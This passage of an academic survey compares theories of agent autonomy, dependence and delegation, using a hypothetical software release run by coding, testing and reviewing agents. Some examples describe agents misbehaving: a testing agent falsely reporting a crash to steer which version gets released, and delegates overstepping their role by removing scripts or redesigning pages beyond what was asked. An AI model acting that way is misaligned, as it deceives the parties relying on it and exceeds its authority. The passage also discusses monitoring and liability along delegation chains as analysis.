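However, the table doesn't provide an overall score, and counting its rows wouldn't give one, because an agent with four minor dependences may have more freedom than one with a single dependence that covers everything it does. The rows also describe different kinds of limits. Schillo and Fischer, who build on Castelfranchi's classification, point out that the need for permission can stop an agent that has all the skills and resources it requires. A better model might remove the coordinating agent's dependence on the coding agent, but it wouldn't remove the need for approval.

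A dependence also matters less when other agents could fill the same role. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence* distinguishes OR-dependence, where any one of several agents would do, from AND-dependence, where an agent needs all of them. If each agent is available 90% of the time, independently of the others, a task that needs four agents at once can go ahead about 66% of the time, while a task that needs any one of three can go ahead 99.9% of the time. With three interchangeable coding agents, the coordinating agent would still need one of them to write the code, but no single coding agent could hold up the release.

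This helps to explain how other agents can make an agent more autonomous, a claim made by Sichman and by Castelfranchi and Falcone. Sichman's definition of autonomy for a goal requires the agent to be able to perform every action itself, so helpers can't make it more autonomous in that sense. In his model, they instead increase the number of goals it can achieve. The claim does hold in the relational sense, because a second coding agent makes the coordinating agent autonomous from the first one for the goal of getting the code written.

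Beliefs also matter, because objective dependence holds whether or not the agents know about it. If the coordinating agent wrongly believes that correcting a spelling mistake requires approval, it will wait for the reviewer's approval every time, although it doesn't depend on the reviewer for that correction. An observer who looked only at its behaviour would wrongly conclude that it depends on the reviewer.

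### Synergy, interference and augmented capability

Dependence theory describes what an agent lacks and who can supply it. Goodrich and colleagues provide a way to describe what agents gain or lose by working together. Write BP(G) for the behaviour potential of a group G, the set of trajectories it can produce, and BP(G + H) for that of the group after the agents in H join it. Then:

synergy = everything in BP(G + H) that is in neither BP(G) nor BP(H)

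interference = everything in BP(G) that is not in BP(G + H)

Two robots have synergy when they push a box together that is too heavy for either alone. A new robot interferes with another if it blocks that robot's way to its goal. In the release, the coding agent and the testing agent have synergy because neither could produce a tested program alone. Two coding agents would interfere if they overwrote each other's changes in the same file.

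Goodrich and colleagues illustrate both effects with 1,800 simulated trials of swarms of 50, 100 or 200 agents, which had to find a goal area and all move there. An agent that found it told its seven nearest neighbours. In an open space, a larger percentage of the bigger swarms reached the goal, which the paper attributes to synergy, since more agents were searching and information spread further. With obstacles, the bigger swarms did worse. When there was one obstacle for every five agents, an average of 20% of the agents in swarms of 50 arrived, but only a small percentage in swarms of 200. The paper's explanation is that obstacles split the swarm into groups that couldn't pass information to one another.

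Neither comparison isolates the effect of adding agents. Larger swarms had a larger goal area, so that all the agents could fit, and this may have made the goal easier to find. The number of obstacles also rose with the number of agents, from ten for a swarm of 50 to 40 for a swarm of 200. The additional obstacles may have caused some of the failure that the paper calls interference.

Augmented capability is the increase in one agent's success potential (the trajectories that reach its goal) when it works with another agent, for example because the other moves an obstacle, supplies information that the first can't sense, or lends it computing power. Goodrich and colleagues rank robots by success potential, so they consider a robot with augmented capability more autonomous than the same robot alone. Help therefore raises autonomy in their account but lowers it under definitions that count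 help.

Their other measure, fulfilment, fits this less easily, because a high value is supposed to mean that a robot has little need of others. In one example, a robot that often fails alone succeeds every time with human help, and they say that its fulfilment becomes 1. This must mean that the robot and the person together need nobody else, since the robot still needs the person. The value therefore depends on whether the helper is counted as part of the system being measured.

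A person who guides a robot has less attention for her own work, so her success potential may shrink. Goodrich and colleagues call this diminished capability. As a result, the arrangement that is best for the robot may not be best for the team. In a hypothetical case where the robot isn't good enough to work alone, they compare a robot that asks before acting with one that acts and then reports. Asking first makes the robot most successful, but acting and then reporting gives the best result for the two together, because it takes less of the person's attention.

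### Designing for interdependence

Johnson and colleagues think that needing less help is the wrong goal for machines that have to work with others, though most efforts to build better machines have pursued it. They give the example of an entirely capable and autonomous person who has no skill at working with others and would fit badly into most everyday situations. They call their alternative coactive design.

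*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) defines an agent as dependent if it lacks a capacity it needs to perform an activity competently, and independent if it has that capacity. Capacity includes knowledge, skills, abilities and resources. The paper defines interdependence as the set of complementary relationships through which the parties to a joint activity manage what they need, or could usefully get, from one another.

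Relying on another agent can create further needs. A blind person may use a guide dog to get around, but the dog doesn't know where she wants to go, so she has to direct it. She has this need only because she uses the dog. Similarly, once the company replaces its reviewer with an agent, somebody has to give that agent its standards and keep them up to date.

Interdependence is hard if the activity can't succeed without it, and soft if it only makes the activity faster, better or more reliable. In the release, the coordinating agent's need for approval is a hard interdependence. An early warning from the testing agent to the coding agent that a function fails in leap years is a soft one, assuming the coding agent would have found the fault later anyway. The dependence table lists only what the agents can't do without, so it leaves out such warnings.

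Soft interdependence is a serious problem for a measure that counts all help. If the testing agent's warning saves the coding agent eight minutes of work, the coding agent's share of the coding falls because the testing agent has done some of it. A developer who tried to maximise that share would build a coding agent that ignored warnings and found every fault by itself, which would make the release slower and perhaps less reliable.

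To find such opportunities, designers using the coactive method list every part of a job, who could perform it and who could support the performer, and then colour each entry. A performer is green if it can do the task, yellow if it is not fully reliable, orange if it lacks some of the required capacity and red if it lacks all of it. A supporter is green if it can make the work more efficient, yellow if it can make it more reliable, orange if it can supply something essential and red if it cannot help. A coding agent that occasionally makes mistakes would be yellow as a performer, and the testing agent would be yellow as its supporter.

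For this support to work, the parties must be able to see relevant facts about one another's work (observability), anticipate one another's actions well enough to rely on them (predictability), and influence one another's behaviour (directability). Making an agent more independent can conflict with these requirements. In Johnson and colleagues' example, a computer lists some options and waits for a person to ask it to choose. If designers let it choose without waiting, it becomes more independent, but the person no longer sees the options or decides when it chooses, so she may be less able to catch a poor choice.

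This is a good argument against treating independence as an end in itself. The evidence that soft interdependence makes teams better is weaker. *Coactive Design* supports the point with its authors' observations that soft interdependence often separates great teams from good ones. The paper also says that it doesn't directly address how to control the overhead of joint activity, which can grow quickly. If every agent has to keep track of every other, four agents make six pairs and 20 agents make 190. Sometimes it will be better to let agents work separately, even if they could help one another.

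Johnson and his co-authors consider a small amount of independence a prerequisite for interdependence, because a partner that can do nothing by itself has little to offer. Their argument shows that a designer who tries to maximise a help-based measure may make the team worse, but it doesn't show that the measure is inaccurate.

### What a defender can reply

A defender of help-based definitions could score the whole system rather than individual agents, counting only what people contribute to it. The score then doesn't depend on whether the coordinating agent and its subagents are one agent or several, or whether the testing function is a tool. A human correction that reaches ten subagents counts once. The rise from 85% to 100% is also correct, because the release no longer needs any human work.

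In exchange, the defender can no longer describe the autonomy of the agents inside the system. A system in which one agent dictates every step would score the same as one in which the agents negotiate as equals. The defender must also decide where the system ends. Suppose another firm supplies the testing agent, and one of its employees spends five minutes supervising the tests. If her time counts, people contribute 20 of 105 minutes and the human-free share is 81%. If it doesn't, the share stays at 85%, and a company could raise its score by moving human work to its suppliers.

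Another reply is to keep scoring individual agents but treat AI users the same as human ones, as Feng and colleagues do. This deals with much of the dilemma. The coordinating agent doesn't lose autonomy by using subagents, because a user is whoever makes the initial request, and the subagents don't make it. If an agent takes over the person's whole role, both requesting and approving the release, the coordinating agent's user is still an approver, so its level stays the same.

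Feng and colleagues' definition is harder to apply when the company still requests the release and the reviewing agent only reviews and approves it. Read literally, the definition doesn't count the reviewing agent as a user, so the coordinating agent might seem to need no approval from its user, even though it can't release anything without the reviewing agent's consent. One could extend "user" to include anyone with the power to refuse, but the measure would then be more about who controls the agent than who uses it.

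Counting AI agents as users also makes the definition less useful to someone who wants to know how much human labour remains. Agents that constantly asked one another for approval would have low autonomy, even if no person had worked with them for a month.

The simplest reply is to claim only that the measure shows how much human labour agents have replaced. The change from 85% to 100% is then correct, because 15 minutes of human work are no longer needed. Help from other agents and the coordinating agent's position should not affect the result. This is probably the best option for an employer or an economist.

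The measure still requires care about which labour to count. If a person now spends five minutes per release checking on the reviewing agent, the share is 100/105, or 95%. The larger drawback is that the measure no longer shows how free an agent is. Even at 100%, the coordinating agent cannot release any version it chooses, because the stricter reviewing agent still rejects one in four.

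## Autonomy as control over one's own decisions

Around 2000, K. Suzanne Barber and Cheryl Martin of the University of Texas at Austin developed an account of autonomy based only on who makes the decisions, not on who does the work. On their account, the coordinating agent in the software release loses no autonomy when others write and test the code, as long as it decides what they do.

### From human help to intervention in decisions

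In *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, Barber and Martin start from the common idea that an autonomous agent is free from human intervention, oversight or control, and then revise it. They first drop the word "human". The original definition suits a system with one agent and one user, but when many agents work together, the user may be far removed from what any one of them does. Autonomy then becomes freedom from intervention, oversight or control by any other agent, human or not.

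A stone on a beach has that freedom too, so they add that the agent must have goals and actively use its abilities to pursue them.

This version is still too strict, because other agents constantly alter an agent's surroundings and tell it things. Barber and Martin therefore count only intervention in the process of deciding how to pursue the goal. They also remove "oversight" and "control" from the wording, since acting on either would require such intervention.

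Finally, they define an agent's degree of autonomy, for a goal it is actively pursuing, as the degree to which it decides how to pursue that goal without intervention by any other agent.

Because the definition leaves out oversight, an agent scores the same whether or not anyone could stop it, provided that nobody does.

### Three kinds of intervention

According to Barber and Martin, other agents can intervene by changing an agent's environment, influencing its beliefs, or determining its goals or tasks. In the release, someone might change the coding agent's environment by deleting a file it was using. The testing agent might change the coding agent's beliefs by reporting that the login page fails. The coordinating agent might give the coding agent a new task, such as removing the login page.

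A single message can do all of these. An order, for example, is also an event in the environment and tells the recipient what the sender wants. Barber and Martin classify each intervention by its primary effect, but concede that doing this reliably may require knowing how the agent works internally.

Only the third kind of influence, assigning tasks to another agent, directly reduces that agent's autonomy. *Adaptive decision-making frameworks for dynamic multi-agent organizational change* (Martin and Barber, 2006) explains that changing an agent's environment doesn't affect its autonomy, and that influencing its beliefs does so only indirectly. An agent has to interpret whatever others tell it, so it is already free at the level of beliefs. But an agent with authority over another can assign it a task without having to convince it of anything. For example, a captain who hears a storm warning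 still decides whether to sail, but an admiral's order to stay in port takes that decision away from him.

Not counting information as a loss of autonomy is sensible in ordinary cases. Otherwise, ignorant agents would be more autonomous than well-informed ones, and the testing agent would make the coding agent less autonomous every time it found a fault.

### An adviser who controls all the information

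Suppose the company has two versions of its program, A and B, and the coordinating agent will release whichever has fewer faults. Its only information comes from the testing agent. To get B released, the testing agent falsely reports that A crashes, and the coordinating agent releases B. Nobody has given the coordinating agent an order, so on Barber and Martin's definition it has decided with full autonomy.

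If the testing agent were honest, the coordinating agent would choose based on the faults, and would release A if A were better, even if the testing agent preferred otherwise. Because the testing agent is dishonest, its preference determines the choice regardless of the faults, just as it would if the testing agent could give orders.

A report is less controlling than an order because the recipient can check it and disbelieve it, but an adviser who controls all the information removes that possibility. Barber and Martin could reply that the coordinating agent still interprets the report for itself. However, agents also interpret orders, and in Martin and Barber's system they can even refuse to carry them out if they accept a penalty.

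They could instead classify the false report as task determination, because its main effect was to settle what the coordinating agent did. However, a truthful warning that A would delete customers' files would settle the agent's choice just as firmly, and few people would call that a loss of autonomy. Deception therefore can't be distinguished from good advice by how strongly it affects the choice.

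The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* distinguishes forces that merely affect which actions we choose from forces that undermine our authority to determine our own actions. The false report seems to be the second kind, because it replaces the coordinating agent's standard with the testing agent's preference. Under Barber and Martin's definition, however, it counts the same as honest advice.

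In slides for the same talk, Barber, Martin and Graser (2002) give each kind of intervention its own dimension of autonomy: environmental isolation, incredulity and self-determination. This allows a partial remedy, since one could report that the coordinating agent has full self-determination but very little autonomy in its beliefs. But "incredulity" is a misleading name for what the agent lacks, because an agent that believed nothing would be no better at choosing a version. The coordinating agent needs a second source of information, such as the ability to run a few tests itself.

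### The thermostat

People disagree about whether a thermostat is autonomous, and Barber and Martin think this is because people have different goals in mind. A thermostat keeps the temperature within a range by itself, but it doesn't choose the setting. Once we assess each goal separately, the only remaining disagreement is over how much each should count toward an overall verdict. Barber and Martin give no rule for weighting the goals, so anyone who wants a single score has to choose the weights, as with the human-free share.

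Other researchers of the period also tied autonomy to a goal. *Situated Autonomy* goes further and applies autonomy to an agent's moment-to-moment choice of action, rather than to the agent over a long period.

A limit of the definition is that it measures how much of the deciding an agent controls, regardless of how much there is to decide. The thermostat has almost nothing to decide if it turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, but it has full autonomy for that goal because nobody intervenes in its decisions. An agent that chooses among thousands of possible plans without interference also has full autonomy. Unlike fulfilment, the degree of autonomy does not measure success, since an agent can have complete control over its decisions and make them badly.

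### Who decides and who carries it out

So that software can represent these degrees, Martin and Barber describe each goal's decision-making framework as three sets, (D, G, C). D contains the agents that decide how to pursue the goals in G, and C contains the agents that have committed to carrying out the decisions. Deciding means creating subgoals, selecting among them and allocating them to agents. Each goal can have only one framework at a time, because otherwise it would be unclear whose decisions to follow.

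An agent's degree of autonomy depends on its place in D. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent in C but not in D is command-driven and sits at 0, while the only member of D sits at 1. Martin and Barber call this sole decision-maker locally autonomous if it decides about its own goal, and a master if it also gives orders to others. Agents that share the decision equally are in true consensus, which falls between 0 and 1. *Autonomy*, by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, compares this account with a stricter one and describes an agent's autonomy as limited in proportion to the number of agents that share the decision. On the simplest reading, each of three equal partners has a degree of one third.

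The full version of the framework also allows some decision-makers to have more weight than others, but weight can be a misleading measure of power. If three agents have 49, 49 and 2 votes and a majority wins, any two can outvote the third, so the agent with two votes has as much power as either of the others.

In the release, suppose the plan specifies what the program must do and leaves the coding and testing agents to work out how.

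| Agent | Goal | Who decides how to pursue it | Agent's degree of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent | Produce the new version | Coordinating agent | 1 |
| Coding agent | Produce the new version | Coordinating agent | 0 |
| Coding agent | Write the code the plan requires | Coding agent | 1 |
| Testing agent | Test the code | Testing agent | 1 |

This definition avoids both sides of the dilemma about whose help counts. The coordinating agent's degree of autonomy stays at 1 even though others do 75 minutes' worth of coding and testing, because they don't decide how to produce the new version. Replacing the human reviewer with an agent that has the same powers doesn't change its degree either, because the definition treats people and other agents alike.

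The reviewer is harder to classify. She doesn't create or allocate any subgoals, so she isn't in D, but she can refuse the result. Martin and Barber leave veto power and sign-off requirements to future versions of the framework. Until then, one could treat "decide whether to release" as a separate goal, with the reviewer as the only decision-maker and the coordinating agent scoring 0. This is accurate, but it makes the coordinating agent's scores depend on how finely one divides the goals.

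### Radar agents that changed who decided

Barber and Martin wanted agents to reorganise while running when conditions change, as companies do. *Sensible Agents* (Barber, Goel and colleagues, 2000) demonstrated the idea with simulated naval radars. Radars on nearby ships interfere with one another if they use similar frequencies. A person with a rule-based program might need hours or days to find the best arrangement, and conditions at sea usually change much faster.

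The 2006 paper reports experiments on whether changing frameworks improves results. Three agents each controlled the frequency of one ship's radar, with the goal of minimising interference. The agents had identical abilities, so differences in competence could not explain any difference in results.

An agent deciding for itself could choose and adopt a new frequency in one round. A master needed two rounds because its orders took a round to arrive. Agents deciding by consensus needed at least three, to make proposals, vote and adopt the winning set of frequencies.

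Martin and Barber compared five arrangements in 72 situations. The situations differed in whether the agents could communicate, whether they could sense the other ships' positions, whether interference went in every direction or only north, and how far apart the ships were. They ran each combination 200 times, for a total of 72,000 simulations.

| Arrangement of the three agents | Situations in which it did best |
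|---|---|
| Each decides for itself | 44% |
| All decide together | 13% |
| One commands another, and the third decides for itself | 13% |
| One commands both others | 4% |
| Two decide together, and the third decides for itself | 0% |
| No clear winner | 26% |

Giving up some autonomy therefore sometimes helped the agents achieve their goals. The 44% may overstate the general advantage of deciding alone, because the agents couldn't communicate in half of the situations, which made orders and votes useless. Systems of four to eight agents gave similar results, and deciding together became slightly more successful as the number of agents grew.

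It isn't clear that control over decisions caused all the differences. When agents decided together, they also sent one another their positions, which Barber and Martin's own classification counts as influence over beliefs. Agents that decided alone did not share positions. They also sometimes accepted a slightly worse frequency in the hope of finding a better one later, which masters never did. Isolating the effect of who decides would require giving every arrangement the same information and search method. Martin and Barber warn that the results depend on how a system implements each style of decision-making and may not carry over to other systems.

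In a second experiment, the agents could change frameworks as they ran. They proposed a new framework, accepted or rejected it, and confirmed the outcome. To decide whether a change was worthwhile, each agent calculated:

desirability = feasibility × (benefit − cost)

Feasibility was 1 if the agent could communicate with everyone involved and 0 if it couldn't. The benefit was the expected reduction in interference, and the cost covered the messages and the penalty for breaking the existing commitment. The agents went through 27 situations in each of 20 scenarios. Agents that could adapt had less interference in every scenario than agents that kept any one arrangement throughout, and less than agents that switched at random.

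The agents in the second experiment had a considerable advantage, because they could look up how well each arrangement had done in each situation in the first experiment. The results show that the benefits of switching arrangements can outweigh the drawbacks for agents that know which arrangement to choose. They don't show how well agents would do in untested situations. Martin and Barber say that a simple set of rules for estimating the benefit worked about as well, so agents may not need so much prior data.

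Any radar agent could also leave an arrangement by telling the others and accepting the penalty. A command-driven agent had a degree of 0 while it obeyed, but it had agreed to obey and could stop. The coding agent in the release also has a degree of 0 for producing the new version, but it can't leave without the company's permission. The degree is the same for both agents because it measures only who is deciding at the moment.

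### Generating one's own goals

Barber and Martin's definition applies once an agent has a goal. Luck and colleagues, by contrast, hold that self-government requires an agent to generate its own goals.

Their SMART framework divides the world into four nested classes. Entities include everything. Objects are entities that can do something, agents are objects that have goals, and autonomous agents are agents that also have motivations. In set notation, with ∅ for the empty set:

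agent: goals ≠ ∅

autonomous agent: goals ≠ ∅ and motivations ≠ ∅

These agents include many things that can't choose an action. A knife is a person's agent while it cuts her steak, because it serves her goal. A cup that holds down Steve's papers is his agent until Mark takes it for his tea. An agent of this sort gets its goals from another agent, which may have got them from a third. To start this chain, Luck and colleagues need a further class of agents that produce goals from their own motivations.

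A motivation, unlike a goal, doesn't specify a state of affairs to bring about. In their example, greed is a motivation that may give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. Each motivation has a strength, which may be fixed or variable. An agent's hunger might grow the longer it goes without food, until it is strong enough to make the agent adopt the goal of finding some. If several goals are available, the agent should choose the one that best serves its motivations without duplicating or undermining the goals it already has.

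On this view, autonomy has no degrees because an agent either generates its own goals or doesn't, though Luck and colleagues note in passing that goal generation might come in degrees. Needing help doesn't reduce autonomy either. Michael may be unable to finish a paper without Steve, but both remain autonomous, since Michael decided to write the paper and Steve can refuse to help. An autonomous agent can also choose to take orders, as people do when they defer to an expert. Unlike the frameworks, this view distinguishes agreeing to obey from having no choice.

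The test is easier to meet than it first appears. An agent in SMART generates a goal by retrieving it from a store of known goals, and its designers can choose its motivations to guide what it does. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, could have a variable called "hunger" that rises as its battery runs down and, above a certain value, makes it retrieve the goal of returning to its charger. This robot appears to meet the definition of an autonomous agent, while a coding agent that designs and writes a whole program at someone's request does not.

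### An agent that chooses every means

Most AI agents in use today resemble the coding agent more than Michael or Steve. Chai and Railton (2025) observe in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people mostly supply the goals, and that the systems are free only to form subgoals and carry out plans. In one of their examples, a passenger names a destination, and a driverless car chooses the route and drives there. In another, AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, chose every move and found entirely new ones, but didn't decide whether to play.

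AlphaZero has full autonomy for the goal of winning a game according to Barber and Martin, but none according to Luck and colleagues, because somebody else gave it the goal.

Barber and Martin's view is more useful for comparing agents like these, because the stricter view puts a coding agent that plans a whole project in the same class as one that needs approval for every line, and puts both in the same class as the knife. Barber and Martin can also account for part of the stricter view by considering a higher-level decision, as they do with the thermostat. The coordinating agent has full control over how to produce the new version but none over which product the company develops next.

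But moving up a level only works if there is a higher goal. If an agent's highest goal is to win at chess, Barber and Martin's definition can't distinguish an agent whose designers gave it that goal from one that developed the goal itself. This distinction matters for some fears about AI. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, associates machines that generate their own goals with the vision of a superintelligence that threatens humanity. He suggests that the more pressing concern may be systems that are autonomous in a milder sense, such as self-driving cars, to which people cede significant control within some domain. Barber and Martin's definition fits this milder sense of autonomy.

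The line between choosing means and choosing goals also depends on how broad the instruction is. If a company tells an agent to release version 5 on Friday, the agent has a definite goal and chooses only the means. If the company tells it to keep making the business more profitable, the agent has to decide whether to release a new version, raise prices or enter a new market. Like greed, that instruction has no end state. If it counts as a motivation, the agent generates its own goals and is autonomous even on the stricter view. The motivation would come from the company, but the motivations of SMART's artificial agents also come from their designers. A company could then make the same agent autonomous by giving it a broader instruction.

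## Autonomy as the discretion left by a delegation

A broad instruction gives an agent more to decide than a narrow one, but Barber and Martin's degree of autonomy doesn't measure this difference. *Towards a Theory of Delegation for Agent-based Systems* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 1998) proposes basing autonomy on kinds and levels of delegation. On this account, an agent's autonomy depends largely on its discretion, meaning the decisions about a task that the delegator leaves to it.

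### Weak, mild and strict delegation

In this theory, one agent delegates to another when it builds the other's action into its own plan, even if the other agent doesn't know. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), Falcone and Castelfranchi call the delegation weak when an agent exploits what another will do anyway. The delegator has a goal, believes the other agent can and will achieve it in time, prefers to get it that way, and so doesn't pursue it itself. Suppose the testing agent in the software release tests all changed code every night for another team. If the coordinating agent knows this, it can plan the release for the morning without asking for a test.

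In mild delegation, the delegator prompts the useful behaviour without any agreement. For example, the coordinating agent might save the new code in a certain folder because the testing agent tests whatever appears there. In strict delegation, the coordinating agent asks for the tests and the testing agent agrees to run them. Both then know that the coordinating agent is relying on the testing agent, which has committed to the task.

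*Delegation as a communicative act* takes the narrower view that an agent delegates by communicating with the delegate, so relying silently on the nightly tests would not count. This view fits ordinary usage better, but the broader one also covers silent reliance, which carries a real risk. If the other team cancels the tests, nobody has any reason to tell the coordinating agent.

Delegation usually means something stronger in organisations. Castelfranchi explains in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents* that a delegator in an organisation also empowers the delegate and passes on resources and some responsibility. The company does this when it gives the release to the coordinating agent.

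### Closed and open delegation

Falcone and Castelfranchi treat a task as a pair, τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the result it should produce. In closed delegation, the delegator specifies the action completely. For example, the coordinating agent might tell the coding agent to change the time limit on line 212 from 30 seconds to 60. In open delegation, the delegator specifies only the result. The coordinating agent might say that the program must stop logging people out while they are typing, and the coding agent then has to find possible solutions and choose one.

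A delegation can also leave open when to act, or whether to act at all. "Fix the login page if it needs fixing" leaves the coding agent to decide what counts as needing a fix, whereas "Fix the login page if it takes more than two seconds to load" gives it a definite condition.

Delegators leave tasks open partly to save themselves trouble, but often also because they lack the local and current knowledge that a full plan would require. The coordinating agent lacks this knowledge if it has never read the code. Falcone and Castelfranchi add that no delegation to an autonomous agent is completely closed, because the agent must at least monitor and adapt its own actions.

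An agent that may decide only how to execute a given plan has what they call executive autonomy. They use the term more narrowly than Castelfranchi's 1995 paper does. An agent that may choose its own plan has planning autonomy, and one that may have its own goals has goal autonomy, which they set aside.

### Openness and control

According to Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The human in the loop of a delegated agent*, a delegate becomes more autonomous as the delegator specifies less of the task, leaves the delegate more decisions, and gives up or hands over more of the control. By control they mean checking whether an action has had the intended results. For example, the coordinating agent could check the code itself, have the testing agent do it, let the coding agent check its own work, or leave it unchecked. Falcone and Castelfranchi also stress how free the delegate is to reopen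 negotiations and how strong the delegation is, from weak to strict.

One agent can have more openness than another but less freedom from control. Suppose a coding agent has to make the login page load within two seconds by any method, while the coordinating agent inspects each change and undoes those it dislikes. Another coding agent receives a list of forty exact edits, and nobody checks its work. The first agent has more to decide but is more closely supervised. The theory has no rule for weighing openness against freedom from control, so it doesn't determine which agent is more autonomous. A security officer worried about undetected mistakes would compare how closely the agents were supervised, while someone who wanted to know who designed the page would compare how much each agent decided.

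The theory is also less convincing about some forms of control than others. A coordinating agent that undoes changes halfway through takes decisions back from the coding agent, while one that only tests the finished page, and accepts any method that works, leaves the choice of method to the coding agent. Both keep control in Falcone and Castelfranchi's sense, so under their theory both reduce the coding agent's autonomy. Barber and Martin go to the opposite extreme and ignore supervision unless it leads to interference.

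How much a delegator leaves open depends on trust, which Falcone and Castelfranchi consider separately for each ability. The coordinating agent may trust the coding agent to find a plan but not to judge whether the result is good enough, so it would leave the plan open and check the result itself. The discretion a delegator leaves reflects what it believes the delegate can do, and as with the Mars rovers, this can be much less than what the delegate can do.

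### Doing more than the delegator asked

A delegate with some judgement may see that a request is badly conceived. Falcone and Castelfranchi classify the delegate's response by how the help it gives compares with the help requested. Suppose the coordinating agent asks the coding agent to compress the images on the login page to make the page load faster.

| Kind of help | What the coding agent does |
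|---|---|
| Sub-help | Compresses only some of the images |
| Literal help | Compresses all the images on the login page |
| Overhelp | Compresses the images on the next page too |
| Critical help | Leaves the images alone and removes a slow script, which makes the page load faster |
| Critical overhelp | Removes the script from the login page and the next page |
| Hypercritical help | Finds that the page exposes passwords and fixes that, leaving the page slow |

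*Redefining User Expectations*, an article on human-robot interaction, defines sub-help as satisfying only part of the delegated task. *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2000) also includes sub-help among the mismatches between what a delegator asks for and what it gets.

Help beyond the literal request is valuable because delegators make mistakes. For example, a delegator might ask an agent to compress the images when they are already small, which would waste effort. But an agent that solves problems for itself is less predictable, and the 1999 paper acknowledges that the agent's solutions will more often differ from what the delegator expected.

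Conflict can arise even when the delegate is trying to help. Another subagent may need the script that the coding agent removed. The coordinating agent may have information that the next update will restore the script, so removing it achieves nothing. Or changing scripts may be outside the coding agent's role. Usually such initiative causes no conflict, because both sides understand that the delegator welcomes it. Falcone and Castelfranchi say the delegate is then entitled to take it.

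Delegates can also expand or restrict the autonomy they receive. Falcone and Castelfranchi suggest that a delegate might do this because it has more or less confidence in itself or in the circumstances than the delegator has. The autonomy an agent exercises can therefore differ from the autonomy it was given. For example, a coding agent that redesigns the login page when ordered to compress images shows a good deal of initiative, even though the order left it almost no discretion.

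### Engaging subagents

Suppose the company asks the coordinating agent to prepare the new version by Friday and lets it decide how. The agent can use that discretion to engage a coding agent and a testing agent. Doing their 75 minutes' worth of work itself would not give it more discretion, but it would have less if the company chose the subagents and wrote their instructions.

Replacing the human reviewer with an agent that applies the same checks doesn't change the coordinating agent's autonomy either, since a third party controls the result in both cases. Barber and Martin's account leads to the same conclusions but doesn't include a role for the reviewer. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's account, she roughly fits the role of the party that holds control, but their notion of control covers only checking, and she can also refuse the release.

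An agent that is free to choose its plan isn't always free to choose who carries it out. Castelfranchi and Falcone's 1998 paper treats whether an agent can subdelegate as a separate dimension of delegation. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found five that can subdelegate by creating subagents. Codex CLI lets the language model choose when to start, instruct, resume and close them. OpenCode offers subagents with set specialisations, such as planning or exploring, and the surrounding program enforces each one's tool permissions. Gemini CLI gives each subagent a turn limit and a deadline, with one last turn to produce output when the time runs out.

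### Can discretion grow along a chain?

Suppose the company lets the coordinating agent choose between password and fingerprint login, and among three databases. That makes six possible designs. If the coordinating agent settles on passwords and leaves the database to the coding agent, three designs remain. It could have passed on all six, but it had no seventh to pass on. In symbols, if D₁ is the set of options that the company leaves to the coordinating agent and D₂ is the set that the coordinating agent may leave to the coding agent, then:

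D₂ ⊆ D₁

Delegated discretion therefore can't grow from one link in the chain to the next, but it can reach the end largely unused. If the coordinating agent passes all six designs to the coding agent, the coding agent chooses among them and also makes hundreds of smaller choices that the company left open without thinking about them.

Supervision can decrease as a task is delegated further. The company might read every message that the coordinating agent sends, while the coordinating agent never checks the coding agent's work. The coding agent then has no more options than the coordinating agent, but it is supervised less, so it is more autonomous on that dimension.

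Constraints can also get lost as a task is delegated. If the company puts the payment page off limits and the coordinating agent doesn't pass this on, the coding agent will treat the page as one it may change. It then has a choice that the coordinating agent left to it but the company did not. Discretion, like dependence, is relative to another party, so the coding agent's discretion has to be assessed separately for each party above it.

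Such losses are hard to spot because there may be no one who knows the whole plan. Falcone and Castelfranchi observe that this happens when a delegator hands over part of a plan and leaves the details open. The delegate needn't know the other parts, and the delegator needn't know how the delegate carries out its part.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes limits that access-control software could enforce along a chain. A delegation could be limited to certain resources, expire at a set time, require the consent of several principals, or extend over at most K links. With K = 2, the company could delegate to the coordinating agent, which could delegate to the coding agent, but the coding agent could not delegate further. According to the paper, restricting resources is more tractable than restricting everything an agent might do. The company could keep the payment page's files from every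 agent in the chain, so a forgotten warning would do no harm. But file permissions would not stop the coding agent from choosing a slow database it is allowed to use.

### A proposal for delegation among AI agents

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) considers delegation chains that cross from one organisation to another. It describes hypothetical markets in which agents advertise tasks, bid for them and pass parts of them on. The paper distinguishes atomic execution, where an agent follows a strict specification, from open-ended delegation, where it may break up an objective and pursue sub-goals. This closely resembles the older distinction between closed and open delegation, but the paper always uses "delegation" in the organisational sense, to mean a transfer of authority and responsibility. It proposes a design and supports it by argument.

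When agent A delegates to B and B delegates part of the work to C, A may be unable to monitor C, because A has no contract with C and B may have reason to hide its supplier from A. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B monitor C and send A a signed report, so that A in effect monitors how well B monitors C. A trusted third party would certify B's methods.

The signature proves that B made the report, but the report may still be wrong. If 10% of C's jobs are faulty and B catches 80% of the faults, 2% of all jobs reach A with a fault and a valid signature. B may catch fewer if it runs on the same language model as C and has the same blind spots. Tomašev and colleagues warn that dependence on a few underlying models could create a single point of failure.

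The proposal defines trust as the delegator's degree of belief that a delegate can carry out a task in line with its explicit constraints and implicit intent. An agent with a good record would work with little intervention, while one with a poor record would face spending caps and mandatory oversight. Agents could inflate their records by accepting only easy tasks. Even an honest record may be poor evidence, since an agent that executed five hundred edits correctly might still choose a database badly. The proposal also discusses separate credentials for separate skills, which would help with this and fit Falcone and Castelfranchi's view that trust varies by ability.

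The proposal also requires a delegator to hand over only tasks whose results it can verify precisely, and to split other tasks further until it can. For a request such as "make the login page pleasant", this might produce a target loading time, a maximum number of fields and a minimum text size. These targets make the result easier to check, but they also reduce the coding agent's discretion. It still chooses how to meet them, but no longer decides what makes a page pleasant.

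Each party in the chain is responsible to the one that delegated to it. If C's mistake harms A, B can't avoid liability to A by blaming C, but it can seek compensation from C. For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority. This could work between firms that have money at stake. In the software release, one company runs all the agents, so dividing liability among them would make no difference to a customer who lost data.

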